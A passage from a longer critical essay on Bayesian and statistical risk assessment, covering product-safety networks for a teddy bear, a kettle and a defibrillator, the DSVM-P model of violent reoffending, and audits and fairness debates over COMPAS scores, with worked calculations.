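| Minor injuries among 20,000 bears | 2,773 | 68 |
| Risk level from the network | Very high | Low to very low |
| Risk level from RAPEX | Serious | Serious |
| Network's recommendation | Intervene, for example by a recall | Probably no intervention |

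A short calculation gives almost the same numbers as the network. The test suggests an average fault rate of 2 in 5,002. Allowing for uncertainty about that rate, the chance that the part comes off at least once in 4,000 uses is about 69%. Multiplying by 10% and by 20,000 gives about 1,380 major injuries. With light use, the chance is about 7.5%, and because a parent prevents four-fifths of the injuries, about 30 major ones remain. The calculation leaves out the manufacturer's record, so the record made little difference to the network's results.

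According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the network can replicate RAPEX's results, but it does so in only one of these two scenarios. Hunte and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their network also counting minor injuries. That cannot be the reason, because counting more injuries cannot lower the bear's estimated risk. The two methods must attach different labels to the same probability of injury.

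Whether 35 seriously injured children is a "low" risk is a value judgement, which the network's builders made when they chose its thresholds. Tolerable risk is also awkward to apply, because the parent gets the convenience of the toy while the child suffers the injury.

Regulators also cannot recall the bear only from careless households. If 10% of families fit the heavy-use scenario and 90% the light-use one, the 20,000 bears would cause about 170 major injuries, over four-fifths of them in the heavy-use group. A network can do this averaging, but somebody needs to find out how families use the toy, and Hunte and colleagues recommend behavioural research for this.

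### A kettle without test data

Hunte and colleagues' second example is a new kettle that might start a fire. Nobody has tested it or knows how many there are, so the researchers use figures from three similar kettles, which had one fault in 2,000 to 2,500 uses. They assume 50,000 to 100,000 kettles, each used about 100 times.

In the first scenario, the manufacturer has a poor record and there are no reported injuries. The network estimates 375 major injuries and recommends intervention. In the second, the manufacturer has an excellent record and there is one reported major injury. The estimated risk is "very low", and the network recommends no intervention.

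Hunte and colleagues attribute the contrast to the prior and the manufacturer's record, but the injury count probably matters more. In the second scenario they enter one major injury as the total. One injury among tens of thousands of kettles is strong evidence that the kettle is safe. (The published fault rate per use, 0.00009, appears to be ten times too high, since 100 uses give a total of only 0.0009.)

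The estimate in the first scenario multiplies a 10% chance of a fault, a 50% chance that precautions fail and a 10% chance of major injury by 75,000 kettles. The absence of injury reports did not change it. That would be right if the kettles had only just gone on sale or if nobody reports injuries. If people had used them for a year and reported every fire, the absence of reports would almost rule out a risk this high.

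The network therefore needs a variable for how likely people are to report an injury. Hunte and colleagues criticise RAPEX for neglecting this, and Fenton and Neil's first pandemic network included a reporting policy for the same reason.

In the later paper *Product safety idioms*, Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2022) turn the approach into reusable patterns and argue that these are enough to build full models for a wide range of products. As with the medical idioms, examples cannot show that two assessors working separately would build similar networks from these patterns.

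### A defibrillator

*A hybrid Bayesian network for medical device risk assessment and management* (2022) applies the method to a defibrillator, a device that gives an electric shock to restore a normal heartbeat. Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, a standard that requires them to manage risk but does not prescribe a method. Many use fault tree analysis, which starts with a failure, such as a defibrillator that gives no shock, and works back to the combinations of faulty parts that could cause it.

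A fault tree needs a failure probability for each part, which is a problem when a part is new. Suppose a battery has never failed in 500 tests. An engineer who enters the observed rate assumes it will never fail. A Bayesian network instead gives an average failure rate of 0.2%, by the same reasoning as for the antibody test that had missed no infected samples. If the battery then fails twice in 5,000 uses after the device goes on sale, the average drops to 0.05%. The network is "hybrid" because it combines continuous quantities, such as this rate, with yes-or-no variables. It covers risk during and after production.

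The 2022 paper reports validating the defibrillator example against real-world data. This is better evidence than the teddy bear or kettle example provides, since the bear's results were compared only with another method. But agreement for one device cannot establish calibration, because many combinations of uncertain inputs will reproduce a single known result.

A stronger test would compare predicted with actual failures across many devices, basing each prediction only on the information the manufacturer had before the device went on sale. Regulators, unlike courts, eventually get outcomes to compare with their predictions, though incomplete reporting would make the comparison imperfect.

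### Interest from the regulator

The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards paid for some of this research, along with Fenton and Neil's company, Agena. The Office published the 2021 summary on the government's website as an independent report, with a statement that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect government policy.

Queen Mary University of London described the model in 2020 as a prototype that could complement existing methods. The 2021 report recommends the model as a check on RAPEX and as the main method where there are no relevant data. Neither document commits the regulator to using it.

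## A prisoner cohort: predicting violence after release

Police records make it possible to check predictions about released prisoners, whereas nobody has compared the teddy bear model with real injuries. *Risk assessment and risk management of violent re-offending among prisoners* (Constantinou, Freestone and colleagues, 2015) presents a network called DSVM-P (Decision Support for Violence Management – Prisoners). It estimates a prisoner's chance of a violent conviction after release and simulates how far treatment for drinking, drug use, anger or mental illness would reduce it. Fenton and William Marsh, who also worked on the trauma network, built it with Anthony Constantinou, a computer scientist at Queen Mary, and two specialists in mentally ill offenders, the psychiatrist Jeremy Coid and the psychologist Mark Freestone.

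### The prisoners and the arrows

Researchers interviewed 1,717 people in prison who were serving at least two years for sexual or violent offences, and tried to interview them again about two years after release. They reinterviewed 1,004, but could not match 13 of them to police records and lost track of another 38. The network's probabilities came from data on the remaining 953 (778 men and 175 women). About a quarter of these people had a new violent conviction within roughly five years.

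The other 764 people, 44% of the original group, dropped out, so the network was not trained on their data. Someone who is hard to find after prison may have a different risk of violence from someone with a settled address.

Coid and Freestone chose the variables and drew the arrows, which connect six groups of factors:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Criminal attitude | Gang membership, criminal family background, violent thoughts |
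| Personality disorder | Impulsivity, anger, abuse or neglect in childhood |
| Socioeconomic factors | Financial difficulties, education, work, living circumstances |
| Mental illness | Paranoid delusions, hallucinations, anxiety |
| Substance misuse | Cocaine, cannabis, ecstasy, hazardous drinking |
| Response to treatment | Responsiveness, failure to attend therapy |

A seventh part of the network combines these groups and adds age, sex, earlier convictions and a psychopathy score, for a total of 89 variables. The experts disagreed about some variables and arrows, and revised the network until they agreed. They also reconsidered it when the data showed no effect where they had drawn an arrow, or a strong correlation between variables they had not connected.

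Some interview answers were missing, so the modellers filled in the probability tables with expectation maximisation, as the trauma team had done. Suppose that 60 of 100 prisoners answer a question about heavy drinking. Of the 30 who drink heavily, 12 are reconvicted of a violent offence, as are 3 of the 30 who do not. Since 12 of the 15 reconvicted prisoners who answered drink heavily, the algorithm counts each reconvicted prisoner who did not answer as 0.8 of a heavy drinker. It counts each of the others who did not answer as 0.4, because 18 of the 45 prisoners who answered and were not reconvicted drink heavily. If 10 of the 40 prisoners who did not answer are reconvicted, the completed table has 50 heavy drinkers, 20 of them reconvicted, and 50 others, 5 of them reconvicted. The reconviction rates are 40% and 10%, the same as among the prisoners who answered, so the algorithm stops.

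This works only if silence is not a sign of heavy drinking. If all 40 silent prisoners drank heavily, the true rate among heavy drinkers would be 22 in 70, or 31%.

### From danger levels to a probability

The network condenses the answers into four "danger levels", for aggression, attitude, mental illness and substance misuse, and one protective level. An earlier draft, *Risk assessment and risk management of violent reoffending among prisoners*, defines these levels. For instance, the substance level is lowest for someone who neither takes drugs nor drinks hazardously, and highest for someone who does both. The protective level depends on whether the person lives in a bail hostel or shelter and whether they are socially withdrawn.

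For each combination of danger levels, the modellers counted violent convictions and days since release, which gives a daily conviction rate with some uncertainty around it. The network then updates this rate with the person's own record. In simplified form, someone who has been out for *t* days and has had *k* violent convictions in that time has this chance of at least one more in the next *n* days:

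$$P \approx 1 - \left(\frac{\beta + t}{\beta + t + n}\right)^{\alpha + k}$$

α acts like a number of earlier convictions and β like a number of earlier days. Setting α to 0.27 and β to 850 closely reproduces the published example. The risk of a violent conviction over the next 2,000 days is 28% on release, 18% after 1,000 days without one, and 13% after 2,000. If the person had two violent convictions in the first 2,000 days, the risk would be 70%.

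The predicted risk falls even though the model assumes that each person's daily rate never changes, because a clean record is evidence that the rate was low from the start. People may also become less violent as they grow older or settle down, but the network cannot represent this change.

### Accuracy on the same prisoners and on new ones

Constantinou and colleagues compared the network with three tools that clinicians already use, all applied to the same 953 people.

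| Tool | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DSVM-P | Bayesian network | 0.78 |
| VRAG | Formula with 12 variables, developed in Canada | 0.72 |
| HCR-20 | 20-item checklist for psychiatric patients | 0.67 |
| PCL-R | 20-item psychopathy checklist | 0.66 |

The network's figure comes from ten-fold cross-validation within the cohort. As with the trauma network, it is probably optimistic, because the experts had already used the same data to adjust the arrows. The comparison also favours the network because its probabilities came from these prisoners, while the rival tools were developed elsewhere. The network also uses the PCL-R score as an input, so it should predict better than the PCL-R alone. A regression fitted to the same prisoners would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

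Another problem is that the inputs include drinking and drug use after release, which nobody can know on the day of release. The researchers asked about them at the second interview, when some of the convictions may already have happened. Constantinou and colleagues do not say whether the AUC depends on these answers.

A 2015 post on Fenton and Neil's blog, Probability and Law, described the new networks as having "much greater accuracy" than the established predictors. Coid, Ullrich and colleagues (2016) later tested the network on separate data from a very large set of National Offender Management Service prisoners, and the AUC fell to 0.70. In *Improving risk management for violence in mental health services*, a report for the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), they wrote that this was better than the other tools on the same prisoners, though perhaps only marginally.

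Coid and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. The new prisoners had committed less serious offences, and the team had to simplify the network because the new records lacked some of its variables. Overfitting to the first cohort could be a third reason. Adding the new prisoners to the training data raised the AUC only from 0.696 to 0.700.

The report gives the positive predictive value (PPV), the negative predictive value (NPV, the share of unflagged people who do not reoffend) and the share of all prisoners whom the network classified correctly. If *f* is the share it flagged, then

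$$\text{share correct} = f \times \text{PPV} + (1 - f) \times \text{NPV}$$

Solving for *f* gives the other rates:

| | Original cohort | New prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Violent reoffending | 25% | 35% |
| Flagged by the network | 34% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 38% | 52% |

Among the new prisoners, the network missed about half of those who reoffended violently, and about half of the people it flagged did not reoffend violently. Because violent reoffending was more common in the new group, the positive predictive value rose even though the network ranked prisoners by risk less accurately.

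None of these results shows whether the probabilities are calibrated. This matters because the network is supposed to show whether treatment can reduce a prisoner's risk to an acceptable level. Constantinou and colleagues expect the network to overestimate reconviction rates slightly, because the data included too few prisoners for some combinations of danger levels. In the same research programme, Coid and colleagues found that their simpler scores ranked offenders well but were poorly calibrated, and recommended testing both in future.

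### Simulating treatment for drinking

The network's main advantage over a checklist is supposed to be that it can compare treatments. For a prisoner who drinks hazardously, the simulation works like this:

1. Enter hazardous drinking, and enter that the prisoner has no problem with drugs, anger or psychiatric symptoms. Leave everything else unknown and set the time at risk to five years.
2. Set alcohol treatment to "no". The probability of a violent conviction is 13.9%.
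3. Set alcohol treatment to "yes" and the response to "full". The program lowers the probability that the drinking continues, which lowers the danger level for substance misuse and therefore the daily rate. The probability of a violent conviction falls to 7.9%.

Treatment would therefore prevent about 60 of the 139 violent reconvictions expected among 1,000 such prisoners. The other treatments give these results:

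| Problem treated | No treatment | Full response | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous drinking | 13.9% | 7.9% | 43% |
| Drug use | 10.3% | 8.2% | 20% |
| Anger | 14.4% | 13.8% | 4% |
| Psychiatric symptoms | 42.9% | 24.5% | 43% |

(The paper prints reductions of 24% for drinking and 9% for drugs, which do not follow from its own probabilities. The NIHR report repeats the 24%.)

The small effect for anger may be an artefact of how it was measured. The experts meant anger as a lasting trait, but the interviewers recorded how angry prisoners felt at the time, which could include anger about the length of the interview.

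The benefits are smaller if the other three problems are unknown instead of absent. Treating hazardous drinking then reduces the risk from 42% to 35%. If all four problems are present, no single treatment makes a meaningful difference.

A prison can offer treatment but cannot control how prisoners respond. If, for illustration, 40% of drinkers responded fully, 30% partly and 30% not at all, the average risk would fall from 13.9% to 10.2%, a reduction of 27% instead of 43%.

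The danger levels can also imply strange advice. A prisoner with high levels for aggression and mental illness has a 64% risk over five years, but one who also has a high level for substance misuse has a 26% risk. Taken literally, this means that treating the second prisoner's drinking and drug use would more than double the risk. Constantinou and colleagues suggest that the lower figure describes disturbed people who are not really criminals. I think small numbers are at least as likely an explanation, because with 953 people spread over 16 combinations, some combinations are nearly empty. Even if their explanation is right, the 26% reflects the kind of people in this group and doesn't predict what would happen if they stopped drinking.

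### What confounding would do

The simulated benefit is real only if drinking causes violence. Constantinou and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why people who misuse drugs or alcohol are more often violent: some substances may make people aggressive, addicts may rob to pay for drugs, and buying illegal drugs may bring people into violent company. Treatment should reduce violence in the first two cases. In the third, someone who stops taking drugs but keeps the same friends may be just as dangerous.

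Age is a simpler confounder. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 released prisoners are young, and that 75% of the young and 25% of the others drink heavily. Suppose also that 40% of the young and 10% of the others commit violence, whether or not they drink heavily.

| | Number | Violent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinkers | 450 | 135 | 30% |
| Others | 550 | 85 | 15% |

A network in which drinking causes this difference would predict that treatment halves the drinkers' risk, but their risk would stay at 30% because drinking has no effect in this example. Comparing drinkers with non-drinkers of the same age would reveal this. In DSVM-P, however, the modellers calculated the rates for the danger levels without separating age groups. Age enters only at the last step, as a correction to a risk the network has already estimated.

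The data on alcohol treatment can be misleading in a similar way. Prisoners who attended treatment and responded may have been more determined to change, and might have drunk less without it. If prisons instead sent the worst drinkers to treatment, the data would understate its benefit, as the clinic's records did for the heart drug.

A model can predict accurately and still have either problem, as in the example of the reversed thermometer arrow. In the age example, the AUC would be the same whether or not drinking caused the violence. A randomised trial of the treatments could answer the question, but so far the team has only simulated the treatments.

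### Patients leaving secure hospitals

The team built a second network, DSVM-MSS, for patients leaving medium secure services, psychiatric units for people whose illness has usually brought them into contact with the criminal justice system. In *Causal inference for violence risk management and decision support in forensic psychiatry*, Constantinou, Freestone and colleagues (2015) used records of 386 patients, 343 men and 43 women. They tested the network by predicting each patient in turn after fitting it to the other 385.

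The records list violent convictions separately from all the violence clinicians knew about. In the year after discharge, 22% of patients were violent but only 5% had a violent conviction. A network that learns from convictions alone, as DSVM-P does, may therefore miss most violence.

| AUC | Any violence, 6 months | Any violence, 12 months | Conviction, 6 months | Conviction, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
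| DSVM-MSS | 0.691 | 0.708 | 0.845 | 0.797 |
| HCR-20 (newer version) | 0.728 | 0.701 | 0.878 | 0.685 |
| SAPROF, a checklist of protective factors | 0.764 | 0.692 | 0.814 | 0.674 |

The network predicted any violence in the first six months less accurately than both checklists. Its best results are for convictions, but only about nine patients had a violent conviction in the first six months, so those AUCs are very uncertain. The twelve-month results combine two predictions, and the second used new interviews at six months, which gives the network an advantage over any tool scored only at discharge. For convictions over twelve months, the NIHR report gives SAPROF an AUC of 0.830, which would be higher than the network's.

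The hospital records contained no information about the effects of specific treatments, so the modellers used effects estimated from 594 mentally ill people in the prisoner cohort. They then performed graph surgery on the treatment variables, but this does not remove confounding from the borrowed estimates. Patients leaving hospital may also respond to treatment differently from released prisoners.

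### What practitioners thought

*Clinical utility evaluation of a Bayesian network in forensic settings*, a chapter of the NIHR report (Coid, Ullrich and Kallis, 2016), describes how the team demonstrated DSVM-P at a stall at two conferences. Twenty professionals tried it on a case while a researcher operated the laptop. Fifteen of them completed a questionnaire, rating statements from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal").

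| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The questions were relevant to managing risk | 4.50 |
| The software chose similar targets for treatment to mine | 4.27 |
| The suggested targets were helpful | 4.25 |
| The software was more useful than tools like the HCR-20 | 3.46 |
| The software might save me time | 3.39 |

These favourable ratings came from people who had chosen to stop at the stall. None of them was a nurse, although community nurses would probably be among the main users. The raters' agreement with the software doesn't show that either was right. Kyrimi's clinicians also trusted a network whose output mostly matched their own judgement.

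The comments were more critical. One person wrote "Numbers confuse me", and another doubted a prediction of 67% for an individual. A third praised the software for avoiding long personality assessments, although it relies on the PCL-R, which is a long personality assessment.

Coid and colleagues conclude in the main report that it is too early to use the networks in clinics. They propose a randomised trial in which some services use DSVM-P and others continue as usual. They note that earlier trials of risk tools found no significant effect on violence. They also want an independent team to test the network, because developers' own studies can report up to twice the predictive performance that independent studies find. In *Violence risk management in mental health services* (2016), a plain-English summary of the research, the team warn that complicated risk scores are "often wrong" and recommend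 combining the scores with attention to practical problems such as housing.

### Social group and error rates

DSVM-P's 89 variables do not include ethnicity, but its predictions can still depend on it. The network includes education, work, living circumstances and criminal relatives. It also records financial difficulties if a prisoner is behind with bills, has had a service cut off or has a low income. Any of these can be a proxy for ethnicity or class if it differs between groups.

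Such inputs matter most when other answers are missing. If two prisoners refuse to discuss drugs, the network estimates the missing answers from the other information about each of them, so their risk estimates can differ because one is in debt. Constantinou and colleagues present this ability to handle missing answers as a benefit. It probably does improve predictions on average, but it also means that a person's risk score can rise because of what other poor people did.

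The proportion of violent offenders who are convicted can also differ between groups. If police catch half of the violent offenders in one district and a quarter in another, a network that predicts convictions perfectly will estimate twice the risk for people in the first district for the same behaviour.

Coid and colleagues report results separately for men and women, but not for ethnic groups or income levels. They don't give error rates, but for the new prisoners these follow from the same equation as before:

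| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Violent reoffending | 36% | 29% |
| Positive predictive value | 53% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 13% |
| False negative rate | 51% | 64% |

A flag is equally reliable for both sexes, but a man who does not reoffend is nearly twice as likely to get one as a woman who does not. The dispute over COMPAS concerns a similar gap between Black and white defendants.

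## Audits of a deployed classifier: error rates in COMPAS scores

DSVM-P is still a research tool, but US courts already use COMPAS, and outsiders have audited it on thousands of defendants. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in the 1990s and does not publish its formula. According to the 2022 paper *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Race is not an input. The program scores the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one, each from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

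An auditor can treat the COMPAS score as a diagnostic test, with a medium or high score as the positive result and a new arrest within two years as the disease.

### ProPublica's audit

The news organisation ProPublica published the best-known audit in May 2016. Its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 matches. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 defendants with two years of records. The first four rows below are calculated from its counts.

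| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Medium or high score (flagged) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.6 | 2.2 |

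ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as positive, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to get one.

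By medical standards, COMPAS is a weak test for both groups. A positive result in the Harvard question had a likelihood ratio of 20, but a COMPAS flag raises the probability of a new arrest only from 51% to 63% for a Black defendant and from 39% to 59% for a white one. Across both groups, 65% of the predictions were right, compared with 55% for a rule that predicts no new arrest for anyone. The violence score did worse, because only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

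ProPublica's data also contain a mistake, because it left out people it could not follow for two years but kept those among them who already had a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive rate, which depends only on people without a new arrest, or the false negative rate. But with ProPublica's error rates and the corrected base rate, Bayes' theorem gives a positive predictive value of about 52% for all defendants together, down from 61%, so about half of the people COMPAS flagged would have had no new arrest.

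### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Flagged defendants had similar rates of new arrest in both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge of bias after finding that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, which has developed its own risk tool, so the defence was not entirely disinterested.

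ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures. ProPublica grouped people by whether they reoffended and then looked at their scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and then looked at how many reoffended.

### Why the measures conflict

Bayes' theorem links the two sets of figures. For a group with base rate *p*, the odds that a flagged person will have a new arrest equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of a flag:

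$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-FNR}{FPR}$$

Here PPV is the positive predictive value, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Solving for the false positive rate gives the formula in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier never produces a false positive.

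For white defendants, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23.5%. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants, their higher base rate would change the first factor from 0.65 to 1.06, and their false positive rate would be 38%. The actual rate is higher, at 44.9%, mainly because COMPAS flags a larger share of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest than of the white defendants who do.

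If Black defendants had the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants, 70% of flagged Black defendants would have a new arrest, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A developer could instead keep these percentages (the positive predictive values) equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculates that the score would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest.

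The same formula accounts for part of the gap between men and women in DSVM-P's predictions.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
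- People without a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows why these conflict. Let *x* be the average score of people with a new arrest and *y* the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \quad \text{so} \quad y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

The last two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs, that is possible only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, meaning the score predicts perfectly. So a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three only if the data are close to one of these two cases. The result applies to any method of assigning risk, so a judge who estimated probabilities without a computer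 would face the same conflict.

### Which measure should count?

The main argument for calibration and predictive value is that a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and 45% for another, the judge would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group.

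The Royal Statistical Society's 2018 submission *Algorithms in the Justice System* goes further and calls ProPublica's criticism "ill-founded". The Society distinguishes diagnosis from prognosis. In diagnosis, the disease already exists and produces the test result, so the error rates are stable features of the test. A test with the same error rates for men and women is therefore fair to both, even if the disease is rarer in women and a positive result is less likely to be correct for them.

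In prognosis, a present condition helps to predict a future event, so the probability of the event given the condition should be the stable quantity. The Society treats COMPAS as prognosis. It calls comparing the past scores of people who did and did not reoffend an "irrelevant backwards analysis" that is logically parallel to the prosecutor's fallacy.

Calibration alone cannot make a score fair, though the Society is right that a forecast should mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a developer ignored individual records and gave every Black defendant a score of 51% and every white defendant a score of 39%, the base rates in Broward County. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated. If a court detained everyone above 50%, it would detain every Black defendant, even those with clean records, and no white defendants.

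COMPAS also fails the Society's own test in a comparison of men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of high-scoring men were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of high-scoring women, so a high score overstates women's risk relative to men's. The Society mentions this bias in a footnote. Northpointe sells a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

The submission warns against misleading statistics in this field but misreports ProPublica's main result. It gives the false positive rates as 58% and 33%, which are close to the shares of *all* Black and white defendants that COMPAS flagged.

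The argument for comparing error rates is based on how the scores affect defendants' treatment in court. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk score brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who would have had no new arrest equals the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk score added 12 months in jail, these Black defendants would serve an average of 5.4 extra months and the white defendants 2.8, though the white defendants had done nothing to earn the shorter time.

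Differences in criminal record explain only part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, charge and number of earlier offences, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

How much the error rates matter therefore depends on what the court does with the score. If a high-risk score led to job training or drug treatment, a false positive would do little harm. The greater injustice might then be to the white defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rates as low risk, because they would miss the help.

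Chouldechova suggests that in some cases the best compromise is to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. But then a court would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Arrests and offences

Arrest records, like the convictions that DSVM-P predicts, omit offenders whom the police never catch. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people in the "no new arrest" column may therefore have reoffended.

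The comparison could change if the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group. Suppose that 65% of both groups reoffended, and that police caught 79% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones. The records would show rearrest rates of 51% and 39%, as they do in Broward County. A score calibrated to arrests would then overstate the risk that Black defendants reoffend, relative to white defendants, because a 50% chance of arrest would correspond to a 63% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and 83% for a white one. The audit data cannot show how much of the difference in rearrest rates arises this way.

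Judges' decisions also affect the records, because researchers learn the outcome only for people whom a judge released. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) mention this problem, called "selective labels", in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*. If judges detain the most dangerous of the flagged defendants, the outcomes of those they release will make the score look less accurate than it is.

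### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than people without training. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's data and wrote a short description of each, giving sex, age, current charge and criminal record. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each person would reoffend within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and the majority view became the crowd's prediction.

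The crowd was right for 67.0% of the defendants and COMPAS for 65.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. A press report collected by the AI Incident Database gives the error rates by race:

| | COMPAS | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 30.9% | 29.2% |
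| False negative rate, white defendants | 47.9% | 40.3% |

These workers did not know the defendants' race, but their errors followed the same pattern. A second group, who did know it, were right 66.5% of the time. The gap can therefore arise without a secret formula or knowledge of race. Predictions from age and criminal record are enough to produce it when groups of defendants differ in those and in their rearrest rates.

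Dressel and Farid also fitted a rule that uses only age and number of earlier convictions. It was as accurate as COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), and its racial bias was nearly identical, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* No version of their algorithms was much more than 65% accurate. Farid suggested in Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* that this may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, and that judges should give a COMPAS score as much weight as the opinion of people answering an online survey.

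Northpointe objected in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score does not use 137 inputs. It said that most of the questions concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and are not used to predict risk. If so, it is less surprising that two facts predict as well as COMPAS. But the company's secrecy makes it easy to mistake all 137 answers for inputs, as the Royal Statistical Society did ten months later.

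#### One person or twenty

The crowd's result does not show that one person predicts as well as COMPAS, and a judge normally decides alone. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same data and found that individual workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80% and averaged 62%. The subtitle of *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, published on the US courts' website, describes the algorithm as more accurate than humans and "as good as a group of 20 lay experts".

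Bansak also treated the share of workers who predicted a new offence as a probability, so that 15 votes out of 20 meant 75%. These probabilities were poorly calibrated because the crowd was too often nearly unanimous about defendants whose futures were uncertain. Two statistical models that used the same seven facts were much better calibrated. However, Bansak fitted these models to data from Broward County, so their success does not show that COMPAS is well calibrated.

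Combining the crowd's predictions with those of COMPAS improves accuracy only slightly. Tan and colleagues found that both were right for 49.0% of defendants and both wrong for 18.9%, while only COMPAS was right for 16.2% and only the crowd for 15.9%. Always choosing the correct prediction when the two disagreed would give 81% accuracy. But the defendants on whom they disagreed had similar ages and records whichever was right, and models built to choose between them gained only a little accuracy.

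#### Harder conditions

Dressel and Farid's workers saw only a few relevant facts, learned at once whether they were right, and judged a population in which about half the people reoffended. Judges rarely work under these conditions. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) varied all three in experiments with 645 participants, who made 32,250 predictions.

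Using the original data and immediate feedback, the researchers reproduced the result: people were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. For violent offences, which only 11% of the defendants committed, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such offences were, which is the same base-rate neglect as in the Harvard question.

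A rule that predicts no violence for anybody would also be right 89% of the time, so Lin and colleagues compared how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. In one set of records from a south-western state, they gave participants ten further facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The half whom participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of the people who returned to prison, compared with 50% for random ranking. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, an older checklist that the designers of COMPAS drew on, and 80% for the researchers' own regression.

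The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but not the participants'. This weakens Farid's suggestion that 65% is near the limit, since the Broward County data contain only a few facts about each defendant. Like the earlier study, these experiments tested members of the public, so they do not show whether judges make better decisions with a risk score than without one. Evidence of this kind is also missing for the trauma network.

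Fenton and Neil criticised Dressel and Farid's study as well, and other researchers have looked for causal explanations of the racial gap.

### Can a score describe one person?

One professional who tried DSVM-P doubted that a figure of 67% could apply to an individual. The psychologists Stephen Hart and David Cooke and the statistician Christine Michie had similarly argued in print that the margin of error for a single person is too wide for any risk score to be useful. As an illustration, they imagined a card game that a player wins 75% of the time and calculated an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal.

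The Royal Statistical Society rejects this argument, saying it confuses two kinds of uncertainty. The player cannot know whether the next card will win, but the probability of winning is exactly 75%, with no margin of error. For a defendant, the probability itself is uncertain because researchers estimate it from past cases. More data can reduce that uncertainty without making the outcome easier to predict.

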